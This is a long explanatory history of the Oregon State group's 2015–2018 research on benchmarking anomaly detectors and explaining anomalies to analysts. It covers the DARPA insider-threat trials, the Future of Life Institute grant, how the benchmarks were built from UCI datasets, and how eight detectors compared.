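# Benchmarking anomaly detectors and explaining anomalies to analysts: the Oregon State work of 2015–2018

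## Outliers, anomalies, analysts and the 2015 grant

Anomaly detection is the task of finding the few points in a large dataset that come from a different process from the rest. Security teams use it to look for intruders, astronomers to look for uncatalogued phenomena, and engineers to catch failing machines and broken sensors. Between 2015 and 2018, a group at Oregon State University led by the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich, Alan Fern and Weng-Keen Wong worked on how to compare detectors, how to explain to analysts why a detector flagged a point, and how to use the analysts' verdicts to correct the detector. *Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, Fern and colleagues, 2016), a keynote at a machine learning workshop, presented this programme and added a theory of how much data a detector needs.

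An anomaly detector starts with a table of numbers. Each row, or point, might be one employee's working day, with columns for emails sent, pages printed and files copied to a removable drive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) describes such a table as a mixture of nominal points, which the ordinary process produces, and anomalies, which some other process produces. No labels show which points are which. The detector uses all the points to give each one an anomaly score, where higher means more anomalous. An analyst then works down the list from the highest score, deciding case by case what is of real interest. In most applications anomalies make up between 0.01% and 1% of the data, so the analyst will run out of time long before reaching the end of the list.

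Emmott and colleagues argue that past anomalies are usually not a good guide to future ones. Attackers change their methods, machines fail in new ways, and cancer is a family of diseases with different mechanisms. The detector therefore has to work from the distribution of the data alone, not from examples of past anomalies.

### Outliers and anomalies

The shape of the data reveals which points are outliers, but an outlier is not the same as an anomaly. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point generated by a different process, and an outlier as a point with low likelihood according to some model. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a computer user who does an unusually large amount of copying and printing for a harmless reason.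 Any reasonable detector will rank this user near the top because they are an outlier, but they are not an anomaly in the sense that a security team cares about. Only someone who finds out the reason for the activity can tell.

Looking for statistical outliers in the hope that they are the anomalies rests on what Emmott and colleagues call the "outliers-as-targets" assumption. They consider it the predominant assumption in the literature and trace a classic wording to the statistician D. M. Hawkins, who in 1980 described an outlier as an observation so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. That suspicion can be wrong in both directions. The heavy printer is an outlier but not an anomaly. Other cases are anomalies that don't stand out statistically, such as an insider who steals documents as fast as colleagues legitimately open them, or a large batch of near-identical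 attacks, which no longer look rare because many similar points lie close together.

The choice of features matters more in anomaly detection than in ordinary machine learning. Emmott and colleagues point out that, without labels, the user can specify the task only through the features. If these include page counts, heavy printers will rank higher, whether or not the user wants to find them.

An analyst may also fail to recognise a true threat that the detector has flagged, especially when each point has hundreds or thousands of features. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the miss rate of the whole system combines the detector's misses with the analyst's. If the detector brings 80% of the anomalies to the analyst's attention and the analyst recognises 70% of those, the system finds 56%. Better explanations could raise that figure without any change to the detector. This practical reason for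 explaining anomalies is separate from the aim of understanding AI systems.

### Scoring a ranked list

Comparing detectors requires a metric for how good their rankings are. The Oregon State papers mostly use two, and both need a test set with known anomalies.

The first is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of nominal points wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold falls. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal point. For example, detector A ranks ten points and places the two anomalies among them second and fifth. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair an anomaly with a nominal point. The anomaly in second place ranks above seven of the eight nominal points and the one in fifth place ranks above five, so 12 of the 16 pairs are in the correct order and the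 AUC is 0.75. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

The second is average precision, or AP. For each anomaly in the ranked list, we compute the fraction of points up to and including it that are anomalies, and AP is the average of these fractions. For detector A the fractions are 1/2 and 2/5, so its AP is 0.45. Suppose detector B ranks the anomalies first and sixth. Its AUC is also 12/16, since the two anomalies rank above eight and four nominal points, but its AP is the average of 1/1 and 2/6, about 0.67. B has the higher AP because it puts one anomaly at the very top, whereas AUC counts every correctly ordered pair equally, wherever it falls in the list.

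AP is hard to interpret without a reference value, because the expected AP of a random ranking depends on how common anomalies are. It is about 0.37 for two anomalies in ten points and close to 0.01 for a long list with 1% anomalies. Lift is the AP divided by this expected value, here about 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B.

Neither measure accounts for how much time the analyst has. B is better for an analyst who can look at only one point, but A is better for one who can look at five, because its top five points include both anomalies and B's include only one. Emmott and colleagues accept that precision among the top *k* points may be more useful in a real deployment, but they leave it out of their general comparison because the right *k* depends on the application.

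### Two kinds of detector

Isolation Forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published in 2008, comes up throughout this work, both as the detector to beat and as the one to build on. It rests on the observation that a point far from the others is easy to cut off from them. Das and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Draw a random subsample of the data and put all of it at the root of a tree.
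2. Pick one feature at random. Pick a threshold uniformly at random between the smallest and largest values that the feature takes among the points present.
3. Send the points below the threshold to one branch and the rest to the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each branch until every point sits alone in a leaf.
5. Build many such trees, each on a fresh subsample. Das and colleagues use 100.
6. For each point, count the nodes on its path from root to leaf, average over the trees, and put a minus sign in front, so that short paths give high scores.

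An example with a single feature shows why the method works. Suppose five employees print 10, 12, 13, 15 and 200 pages. The first threshold is chosen at random between 10 and 200, so it has a 185/190 chance, about 97%, of falling between 15 and 200 and immediately isolating the employee who printed 200 pages. The employee with 13 pages then takes two or three more cuts to isolate. One tree is unreliable because it depends on a handful of random choices, but the average over a hundred trees is fairly stable. The method never computes a distance or fits a distribution, and it doesn't explain why someone would print 200 pages.

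A density-based detector fits a probability density to the data, for example a weighted sum of bell-shaped Gaussian clouds (a Gaussian mixture), and ranks points from the lowest density to the highest. The density gives "improbable" a direct meaning. With Gaussian mixtures, the density can also be computed over any subset of the features, which the explanation methods of Siddiqui and colleagues depend on. But estimating a density can require a lot of data. *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, a 2016 theoretical paper by Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, cites a standard result that, for a common type of density estimate with *N* points and *d* features, the error shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −4/(4+*d*). Halving the error therefore takes 2 to the power (4+*d*)/4 times as much data, which is four times as much with four features, 64 times with twenty, and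 about 67 million times with a hundred.

### Insider threats and DARPA

The group had roughly a hundred features to deal with in the project that first funded this research. The project was part of Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales, a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to find employees who abuse their access to an organisation's computers. *Analyzing Data To Pinpoint Rogue Insiders* (Lemos, November 2011) reported funding of $9 million over two years for a joint effort by the Georgia Institute of Technology and four other organisations. These were the defence contractor SAIC (later Leidos), which led the team, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Massachusetts.

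*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, presented by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues at a 2013 conference, describes the set-up. Monitoring software recorded the logins, file accesses, emails, printing and browsing of about 5,500 people at a company whose name remains confidential, for a total of about 5.5 million actions a day. An independent red team, a group that plays the attacker, wrote scenarios based on real insider cases and added matching activity to the records of selected employees. The additions affected about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days (one user's activity on one day). The researchers learned which activity had been added only after submitting their rankings.

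The design provides known answers to score detectors against, which are rare in security data. However, an analyst would have to judge whether the original activity was legitimate, and the team assumed that all of it was because malicious insiders are so uncommon. Flagging a real thief among the 5,500 would therefore have counted as a false alarm. The inserted cases also all came from scenarios that someone had thought of, and Senator and colleagues warn that their metrics are only as informative as those cases.

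Oregon State contributed four detectors. Two were density-based, a Gaussian mixture and an ensemble of such mixtures. The third predicted each feature from the others and flagged points whose features were hard to predict. The fourth, and most unusual, split the data at random into two halves and trained a flexible classifier to tell them apart. That task is impossible because the split is random, and the detector flagged the points that the classifier kept overfitting. In October 2012 this detector ranked all six of the month's target users in the top 5%. That is a good result statistically, but an analyst might still have to go through about 275 names to find the six.

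The September trial, with 98 inserted user-days, shows that a detector with a high AUC can still place few inserts near the top of its ranking, where an analyst would look first. A general-purpose detector from Massachusetts reached an AUC of 0.970, but only two of its top 50 user-days were inserts. A detector built for one scenario, in which an ambitious employee recruits others to steal intellectual property, had an AUC of 0.806 and put nine inserts in its top 50. In the top 5,000, the general detector had 72 inserts and the specialised one had 48, so the better choice depends on how many user-days the analyst can review.

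Oregon State's later work on benchmarks and explanations follows fairly directly from this project. The company's data had to stay in a closed test facility, and Emmott and colleagues give this kind of restriction as a reason why the field lacked shared test data and why they built public benchmarks. Two years before the Future of Life Institute became involved, Senator and colleagues ended their paper with the hope of generating explanations that human analysts could understand. They thought such explanations were key to a system that analysts rather than computer scientists could use.

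### What the Institute paid for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, drew on donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project for its AI safety research grants. Its public entry for Dietterich's project, *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, lists a recommended amount of $200,000 but no award date. The year 2015 comes from the grant number, 2015-145014, which Emmott and colleagues give in their acknowledgements.

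The proposal was about AI systems that act in the world, rather than analysts reading ranked lists. Its central idea was the "unknown unknown", which *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) explains as an aspect of the world that a computer's models leave out altogether. Known unknowns, by contrast, are uncertain things that the computer can reason about explicitly, such as the roll of a die. A system that maximises expected utility handles known unknowns well but can go badly wrong on unknown unknowns. The proposed systems would first make sure that their actions avoid unsafe outcomes, and only then maximise utility. They would ask humans for help with situations they could not handle.

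In the technical abstract, Dietterich's team proposed two approaches. The first was to extend conformal prediction, in which a classifier outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the right label at a rate the user chooses. That rate is guaranteed only for inputs from the same source as the training data, which excludes objects of a class the classifier has never seen. The method decides which labels to include using a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an example fits a label. The team proposed to build anomaly scores into this score so that strange inputs would fit no label well. The second approach was to develop new algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by trial and error, to minimise the risk from unknown unknowns. Under both approaches, a system should monitor as many variables as possible, including ones with no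 apparent bearing on its task, because an anomaly or an unintended side effect might show up in any of them.

The project's title includes the words "transparent" and "explanation", but neither the published summary nor the abstract contains a plan for explaining anything. It is also unclear what "transparent" means here.

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, gives the Institute's account of the first year. The team had found that existing conformal predictors failed on unfamiliar classes, which strengthened the case for a new method, but it had not yet developed one. Most of the reported progress was in anomaly detection itself. The team had added random rotations of the data to Isolation Forest, which helped when features were strongly correlated, because the original method can only cut parallel to the axes. It had worked out rules for when to stop adding trees. It had also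 tried a more elaborate statistic than the average path length, as the proposal had promised, and dropped it when performance did not improve. It stopped developing detectors based on overfitting, the idea behind its most unusual insider-threat detector, because it judged Isolation Forest fast and good enough to build on.

The largest change was an unplanned decision to rebuild the team's anomaly detection benchmarks from scratch, evaluate more algorithms and redo the analysis. Reviewers of an earlier journal manuscript had raised objections, and the team was also dissatisfied with parts of the work. The new collection left out configurations in which no detector could beat chance, and the revised text of Emmott and colleagues reports the results. This seems a defensible use of an AI safety grant, though it may look like a detour, because both proposed routes would have depended on an anomaly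 detector and the team had no trustworthy way to choose one.

The first-year account contains no results on reinforcement learning. It describes only a plan to use Isolation Forest in imitation learning, a related setting where a system learns by copying demonstrations, if the Institute renewed the grant. An interview on the same page mentions a 2018 conference, so it was evidently added later, but it still places the control of agents such as robots and self-driving cars in the next stage of the research. By then the classification half of the project had produced a method for detecting unfamiliar objects that came with a guarantee, described in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018).

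### The one listed publication

The Institute's page lists a single publication, the 2016 theoretical paper on rare patterns. Detectors such as Isolation Forest do well with dozens of features and little data, even though density estimation should be hopeless there. Siddiqui and colleagues propose that these detectors estimate how often the data fall into certain regions, or patterns, such as boxes bounded along a few features, and never estimate a density. For a pattern *h*, let *P(h)* be the probability that a data point falls inside it and *U(h)* the probability if the points were spread evenly over the whole space. The ratio *f(h) = P(h)/U(h)* measures how rare the pattern is compared with chance. A point counts as an outlier if it lies in at least one pattern with *f(h)* no greater than a threshold *τ*.

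A detector has to estimate these ratios from a sample, so the paper allows a margin of error *ε* and a failure probability *δ*. It asks that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the detector flag every outlier and pass every point whose patterns all have ratios above *τ + ε*. For a finite collection *H* of patterns, it is enough to have

*N* ≥ (2 / (*ε*² *U*min²)) × log(2|*H*| / *δ*)

training points, where |*H*| is the number of patterns and *U*min the smallest *U(h)* among them. The number of patterns enters only through its logarithm, so a much richer collection costs little extra data, in sharp contrast to the exponential growth for densities. The catch is in *U*min, which the paper's headline formula absorbs into a constant. A box that covers half the range of each of ten features has *U(h)* of about 0.001, and squaring it multiplies the bound by a million. The theory is comforting for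 simple patterns and much less so for complicated ones, and the paper itself claims only a partial explanation.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. On three benchmarks with 9, 10 and 50 features, the group trained detectors on samples of 16 to 32,768 points and averaged 50 repetitions at each size. Performance levelled off at around 1,024 points in every case, and the number of features had no visible effect on how quickly this happened. In a few cases, however, AUC fell as the data grew, which should not happen in supervised learning. The most striking fall was for one scoring method on a benchmark derived from space shuttle data. Siddiqui and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the score and the meaning of "anomaly" in that benchmark, since more data made the detector better at measuring statistical rarity, which was not quite what the labels recorded. The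 heavy printer example has the same problem, and a larger sample does not fix it.

### Who paid for which paper

The two funders supported the same people at overlapping times, so their money is hard to separate. The final report on the DARPA contract, *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning* (Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips, 2017), lists five Oregon State graduate students on full support, including Andrew Emmott and Shubhomoy Das, who were first authors on the benchmark and feedback papers. It also lists the papers that acknowledge the contract. The following credits combine that list with the papers' own acknowledgements.

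| Work | Credits DARPA funding | Credits the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Insider-threat trials, 2013 (Senator and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| First benchmark paper, 2013 | Yes, according to Reardon and colleagues | No, it predates the grant |
| First explanation paper, posted February 2015 (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Yes, according to Reardon and colleagues; the posted text names no funder | No |
| Rare-pattern theory, 2016 (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
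| Rebuilt benchmarks, 2016 (Emmott and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback for Isolation Forest, 2017 (Das and colleagues) | Yes | No |

The acknowledgements show a fairly clear pattern of funding. The benchmark and theory papers credit the Institute. The first explanation paper and the 2017 feedback paper, which come closest to the "transparent" in the grant's title, grew out of DARPA's effort to detect disloyal employees. Acknowledgements are only a rough guide to who paid for what, since a salary from one source frees time for work under another.

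## How the benchmarks were built from real data, 2013–2016

Before 2013, researchers had no standard set of problems on which to compare anomaly detectors. They usually tested a new detector on data from a single application, on data they had generated, or on a labelled dataset collected for another purpose. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*, proposed building a large family of test problems from public data instead. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) expanded this six-page workshop paper into a long manuscript with the same title. The 2016 revision, retitled *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, describes the rebuilt collection that the Institute's grant helped pay for.

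### Problems with the earlier test data

Data from a real application can show what it takes to do well in that application, but other researchers often cannot use it, as with the insider-threat records. Oregon State University's project page described the existing benchmarks as "either proprietary or else very artificial". Dietterich and colleagues add that some were very easy, such as a widely used network intrusion dataset from 1999. Even a public application dataset is only one dataset. Emmott and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that researchers had no independent way to judge how hard it was and could not produce controlled variants of it.

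Synthetic data let the experimenter control how many anomalies there are and how far they lie from the rest of the data. But real data are usually much messier, so success on synthetic data may not carry over. Emmott and colleagues support this point by citing two critiques of DARPA's 1998 and 1999 intrusion detection tests.

The third option was to take a classification dataset, in which every point has a class label, and call one or more of the classes anomalous. The data keep the irregularities of real data, and points of different classes plausibly come from different processes. Most researchers used such datasets unchanged, so if one class held 30% of the points, 30% of the points were anomalies. A few had modified the datasets, for example by removing points from the anomalous class to make it rarer. The Oregon State group wanted to make such changes systematically, to several properties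 of the data at once.

### Four requirements

The group set out four requirements for a good collection of benchmarks:

1. The nominal points come from a real-world process, not from an assumed distribution such as a Gaussian.
2. The anomalies also come from a real-world process, but a different one. They should not simply be the extreme points of the nominal distribution.
3. There are many datasets, and the collection keeps growing. With only a few, researchers may end up developing detectors that work on those few and nowhere else.
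4. Each dataset has a known place on a set of well-defined dimensions, which experimenters can vary to find out where each detector is strong or weak.

The second requirement keeps the test from being circular. If the benchmark's anomalies were outliers by definition, the assumption that targets are outliers would always hold, and the test could not measure how often it holds in practice.

### Choosing and relabelling the mothersets

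The group built the benchmarks from datasets in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. It took every dataset that met fixed criteria, without considering how well any detector performed. Each had to be a classification or regression problem (one where the task is to predict a category or a number), with at least 1,000 points, no more than 200 features and no time series. The group ignored non-numeric features and accepted no missing values, except in a dataset on communities and crime, where it could drop the incomplete features.

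Nineteen datasets qualified, and the group called them mothersets because each would produce many benchmarks. Four have two classes, ten have more than two, and five are regression problems. The group rescaled every feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then divided each motherset into candidate nominal points and candidate anomalies.

For a motherset with two classes, the smaller class supplies the anomalies, which leaves plenty of nominal points to mix them with. If the classes are the same size, the one with the greater variance supplies the anomalies, because a more varied pool makes it easier to choose either scattered or clustered anomalies.

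A regression motherset has no classes, so the group split each one at the median of the value to be predicted. In the concrete data, for example, mixes of above-median strength went into one pool and the rest into the other. The group then used the rules for two-class mothersets to choose which pool was anomalous.

Mothersets with many classes require a choice about which classes to group together. The group wanted the two pools to be hard to tell apart, and trying every possible grouping would often take too long. It used a shortcut:

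1. Train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the original classes. For each point it outputs a probability for every class.
2. Build a confusion matrix *C*, where *C[j,k]* is the total probability that the forest gives to class *k* over all points that really belong to class *j*.
3. Draw a graph with one node per class, and give the edge between classes *j* and *k* the weight *C[j,k] + C[k,j]*. A heavy edge joins two classes that the forest often confuses.
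4. Find the maximum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the classes without loops and has the largest total weight.
5. Colour the nodes with two colours so that no edge of the tree joins two nodes of the same colour. One colour becomes the nominal pool and the other the anomalous pool.

Suppose there are four classes, and the edge weights are 30 for A–B, 20 for B–C, 15 for C–D, 5 for A–C, 4 for B–D and 2 for A–D. The tree keeps the first three edges. Colouring it puts A and C in one pool and B and D in the other, so edges between the pools carry 67 of the total weight of 76. The method only approximates the most confusing split, but it also tends to put a variety of classes in each pool.

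Some classes are so distinct that no grouping of them makes the anomalies hard to detect. In the 2015 manuscript, four of the ten multi-class mothersets, including those of printed letters and handwritten digits, yielded only the easiest kind of anomaly.

### The four dimensions

The program then fills each benchmark from the two pools one point at a time, up to 6,000 points, and accepts only points that fit the chosen settings. The settings cover four dimensions, and each dimension also has a control setting, in which the experimenter does not adjust it.

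| Dimension | What it measures | Levels | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point difficulty | Probability that the anomaly is nominal, according to a classifier that knows the labels | Below 1/6; 1/6 to 1/3; 1/3 to 1/2; 1/2 and above | Anomalies of any difficulty |
| Relative frequency | Share of anomalies in the benchmark | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | Whatever share the pools provide |
| Clusteredness | Log of the nominal variance divided by the anomaly variance | Scattered or clustered selection | No selection by distance |
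| Feature irrelevance | Growth in the average distance between points after adding noise features | 1.2, 1.5, 2 | No noise features |

**Point difficulty** measures how much an anomaly resembles the nominal points. Ideally, an oracle that knows both processes would compute *P(nominal | x)*, the probability that a point *x* came from the nominal one. The group approximated the oracle with kernel logistic regression, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries and outputs a probability. Unlike the detectors under test, this classifier was given the labels. An anomaly with a score of 0.05 is easy to recognise, while one with a score of 0.6 is hard enough that, even with the labels, the classifier rates it as more likely nominal than anomalous. The group doubted that benchmarks made of anomalies scoring above 0.5 resemble any real application, but included them to see their effect.

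The score has two limitations. First, a low score means that a classifier trained on labels can separate the point from the nominal ones, but the point may not be an outlier. A compact class just beside the nominal cloud may be easy by this measure but hard for a detector that looks for isolated points. Second, the classifier learns from the two pools before anomalies are made rare. In a motherset split equally between nominal points and anomalies, the odds that a point with a score of 0.3 is nominal are 3 to 7. If nominal points are 999 times as common as anomalies in the finished benchmark, those odds become about 428 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. The bands are therefore best read as a relative scale of difficulty.

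**Relative frequency** is the simplest dimension to control, because the program only has to draw the right number of points from each pool. Most published experiments had used between 1% and 10% anomalies, and some as many as 30%. Emmott and colleagues added lower levels, but these were still far above the rates in many security applications, which they put at an estimated one in 100,000 or one in a million. A benchmark had at most 6,000 points, so at those rates it would usually contain no anomalies.

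**Clusteredness** stands in for something that the group could not measure directly, namely how many different processes produce the anomalies. Several kinds of attack would probably leave scattered points, and one kind repeated many times would leave a tight group. The formula is

log(*σ*²nominal / *σ*²anomaly),

where *σ*² is the variance of the selected points. A value above zero means that the anomalies are packed more tightly than the nominal points, and a value below zero means that they are more spread out. To make a cluster, the program picks one candidate anomaly at random and adds its nearest neighbours from the anomalous pool. To scatter the anomalies, it uses a facility location algorithm, which spreads points out as a planner might spread depots over a region. Variance is a crude stand-in, since two tight groups far apart would count as scattered even though each group could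 fool a density-based detector.

Clustering worked much better than scattering. The 2015 manuscript reports that, across the 17,528 benchmarks in which the program had any choice of anomalies, the clustering procedure produced a value above zero in 95% of cases. The scattering procedure produced a value below zero in only 64%, and in 43% when the motherset had two classes. A single class may not contain enough variety, and restricting the anomalies to one difficulty band narrows the choice further.

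**Feature irrelevance** reflects the common practice of including every feature that might help. The program picks an original feature at random and creates a new column by giving each point a value drawn at random from that feature's values. The new column has the same distribution as a real feature but carries no information about which points are anomalies. The program keeps adding such columns until the average distance between points grows by the desired factor.

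### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter wants to draw a benchmark of 6,000 points from a motherset, with a relative frequency of 0.001, easy anomalies and tight clustering. The benchmark will have 6,000 × 0.001 = 6 anomalies and 5,994 nominal points. The program discards every candidate anomaly with a difficulty score of 1/6 or more, picks one of the remaining candidates at random and adds the five closest to it. If the nominal points have four times the variance of these six anomalies, the clusteredness is log 4, or about 1.4.

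The average distance must then double. When features are on the same scale, each adds about the same amount to the squared distance between two random points, so the distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. To multiply the distance by *α*, a dataset with *d* features therefore needs about (*α*√*d*)² = *α*²*d* features in total. For *α* = 2 and *d* = 10, that makes 40, so the program adds 30 noise features. About three in four of Isolation Forest's random cuts would then use a noise feature. At the lower levels, the program adds four or five noise features for a factor of 1.2 and about a dozen for 1.5.

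A detector's score on this benchmark depends on where it ranks only six points. One lucky or unlucky placement can change the score considerably, so it makes sense to build several benchmarks with the same settings and average the scores.

The four dimensions, including their control settings, allow 5 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 360 combinations for each motherset. Many mothersets lack the points needed for some combinations, such as those with only easy anomalies. The final collection has 25,685 benchmarks.

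### Control groups and the synthetic motherset

The control settings let experimenters test whether the dimensions matter. Without them, an experimenter could show that hard anomalies are harder to find than easy ones, but not how either compares with an unmanipulated dataset. A benchmark at the control settings is close to what earlier researchers used when they only relabelled a dataset.

The comparison gave less clear results for clusteredness than for some other dimensions. Scattered anomalies seemed easier to find than clustered ones, but Emmott and colleagues could not distinguish either setting from the control. They suggest that the choice of selection procedure may be too coarse a measure, because it does not reflect how clustered the selected anomalies turned out to be. When they used measured clusteredness instead, it had a statistically significant effect.

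The group also added a twentieth, artificial motherset as a control. Its 10,000 nominal points have ten independent features, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Its 10,000 candidate anomalies are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube that runs from −4 to 4 along every feature. The average squared distance from the centre is 10 for the nominal points and about 53 for the anomalies, so most anomalies lie well outside the nominal cloud. The first two requirements rule out toy problems like this, and the group used it only as a reference point. The benchmarks from real data generally proved harder, though the group accepts that a different artificial design might have been more demanding.

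### From the workshop paper to the rebuilt collection

The construction changed considerably over three years, as the following comparison shows.

| | 2013 workshop paper | 2015 manuscript | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 4,369 | 24,800 | 25,685 |
| Mothersets | 19 | 19 | 19 and one synthetic |
| Dimensions varied | Difficulty, frequency, clusteredness | The same and feature irrelevance | The same four |
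| Clusteredness | Ratio of variances | Log of the ratio | Log of the ratio |
| Limit on size | 10,000 points per motherset | No general limit | 6,000 points per benchmark |
| Control groups | None | None | One for each dimension, and the synthetic motherset |

In 2013, Emmott and colleagues listed irrelevant features among the important dimensions but left them for later because they saw no realistic way to vary them. They eventually settled on drawing the noise from real feature values. They aimed for 40 benchmarks at each combination of settings, or 30,400 in total, but ended up with about a seventh of that. If a motherset had *N* suitable anomalies and each benchmark needed *K*, they built at most *N/K* benchmarks so that these would not all contain the same few points.

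The 2016 revision also introduced checks on the finished benchmarks. The group left out those on which no detector beat chance. It also ran a trivial detector, which scores each point by its distance from the average of the data, to find benchmarks that were too easy.

The benchmarks are less varied than their number may suggest, because all but the synthetic ones come from the same 19 sources, and benchmarks from one source share many of their points. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) therefore count the Oregon State work as 20 datasets in *MACRODATA*, a much larger collection for the same purpose. Thousands of variations on 19 problems only partly meet the third requirement, which was to have many datasets so that researchers would not tailor detectors to a few problems. The method is easy to extend, however, because anyone with another labelled dataset can apply the same steps to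 it. The university's archive has offered the construction software for download since July 2018, under the title *Anomaly Detection Meta-Analysis Benchmarks* (2018).

### Are relabelled classes really anomalies?

Half of the concrete mixes in the strength data are candidate anomalies. An engineer would be unlikely to call a mix anomalous just because its strength fell on one side of the median, and the letter G is not an anomaly among capital letters. If the labels are unrelated to what people mean by an anomaly, a detector's success at finding the labelled points may be weak evidence of its value in practice.

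The group's main defence is that, by its definition, an anomaly only has to come from a different process and need not be harmful, surprising or even rare. Emmott and colleagues argue that different classes result from different processes, and the sampling then makes one of them rare. Detectors are not given the labels, so finding a handful of points from one class among thousands from another is much the same task as finding a handful of intrusions among thousands of ordinary logins. The alternatives also have serious drawbacks, because invented anomalies do not come from a real process and genuine ones are mostly unavailable.

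This defence works well for the MAGIC telescope data, where the two classes, gamma rays and background particles, have different physical origins. It is weakest for the regression problems. The authors claim a meaningful difference only to the extent that high and low values come from different processes, and there is little reason to think that the process behind a continuous quantity such as strength changes at the median.

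The difficulty scores in the 2015 manuscript support this distinction. In mothersets with two classes, 86% of the candidate anomalies fell into the easiest band, compared with 66% in those with many classes and 14% in the regression problems. The spread in the regression data is what one would expect if the two halves came from a single process split at an arbitrary line, though Emmott and colleagues present it as an advantage because it lets an experimenter choose any level of difficulty. Restricting a benchmark to easy anomalies helps by removing most of the points near the line, but those that remain may be closer to the tail of one distribution than to the product of a second process. The second requirement was meant to exclude such tail points.

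A related concern is that researchers can choose which class to call anomalous. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, a review of twelve popular methods, found that earlier comparisons had made this choice inconsistently, which left their results ambiguous. The Oregon State rules determine the anomalous class so that the experimenter doesn't choose it, which makes comparisons fairer but doesn't make the class more realistic.

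Later benchmark builders have tended to test detectors on relabelled classes separately from anomalies such as fraud and faults. Ding and colleagues call the outliers in the Oregon State collection real but "statistical", and reserve "semantic" for the second kind. Emmott and colleagues had used "semantic" for any difference in the underlying process, so the disagreement is partly about terms. Ding and colleagues nevertheless built one collection of 790 datasets with semantic anomalies and another of 856 in which one class of a classification problem is set against the rest. They evidently still think relabelled classes are worth testing on, but no longer as a substitute for fraud or faults.

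Perhaps no single collection of datasets can show which detector is best. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) argue that what separates an anomaly from a nominal point depends on the application, and that averaging results over very different datasets hides which detector suits which purpose. They propose grouping applications by shared properties and comparing detectors within each group. Their provisional list of properties includes the share of anomalies, the number of features and whether the anomalies are clustered. These overlap considerably with the Oregon State dimensions, but the list also includes practical matters that the earlier work left out, such as whether results are needed in real time and whether a missed anomaly is worse than a false alarm.

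On this view, the relabelled classes are useful for showing how a detector responds when anomalies become rarer, more clustered or harder to distinguish, but much less useful for predicting how many real intruders it will catch. Making that prediction would require working out where a given application lies on these dimensions. Emmott and colleagues asked for more work of this kind, and Röchner and colleagues conclude that no existing classification of anomaly detection problems provides what such benchmarks would need.

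## What the comparison of detectors found, and how it has held up

Emmott and colleagues ran eight anomaly detectors on each of their 25,685 benchmarks. Isolation Forest had the best average results, but the choice of detector mattered much less than the choice of data. Later and larger comparisons have mostly supported the finding that data matters more, but Isolation Forest no longer has the best average results.

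### The eight detectors

The group chose two detectors from each of four families, starting with the density-based ones:

- Robust kernel density estimation (RKDE) places a small bell-shaped bump on every data point and adds the bumps up to get a density. It is "robust" because it gives outlying points less weight.
- The ensemble of Gaussian mixtures (EGMM) fits mixtures of one to six Gaussian clouds to random resamples of the data, drops the numbers of clouds that fit poorly and averages the rest.
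- The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around most of the data and scores points by how far outside it they fall.
- Support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest sphere that encloses most of the data, after a transformation that lets the sphere take other shapes in the original space.
- The local outlier factor (LOF) compares a point's average distance to its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours.
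- Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) measures the angles between pairs of neighbours as seen from the point. From outside a crowd, everyone else lies in roughly the same direction, so angles that vary little give a high score.
- Isolation Forest counts the random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest.
- LODA averages many histograms, each built from a random one-dimensional projection of the data.

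The group mostly followed published rules in setting up these detectors, but two of its choices affect how its results compare with later ones. It grew Isolation Forest's trees on samples of 2,048 points, rather than the 256 its inventors suggest, because 2,048 worked best in this study. For LOF, it set the number of neighbours to 3% of the dataset, the smallest share at which the software ran reliably. This makes LOF much less local than usual, since a benchmark of 6,000 points would use 180 neighbours.

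### Beating a random ranking

A random ranking will sometimes score well on a benchmark with only a few anomalies, so the group tested every result against chance. For each combination of anomaly and nominal counts, it generated a million random rankings and found the AUC and the average precision that only one in a thousand exceeded. A detector passed if it beat that value (a significance level of 0.001), and a benchmark failed if none of the eight detectors passed.

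Forty-one percent of the benchmarks failed by AUC, and 51% failed by average precision. For benchmarks made from the yeast data, the failure rates were 97% and 98%. Benchmarks made from regression problems also failed often, at 52% by AUC, compared with 25% for those made from datasets that originally had two classes. Emmott and colleagues advise against using the yeast, letter-recognition and year-prediction data in future experiments.

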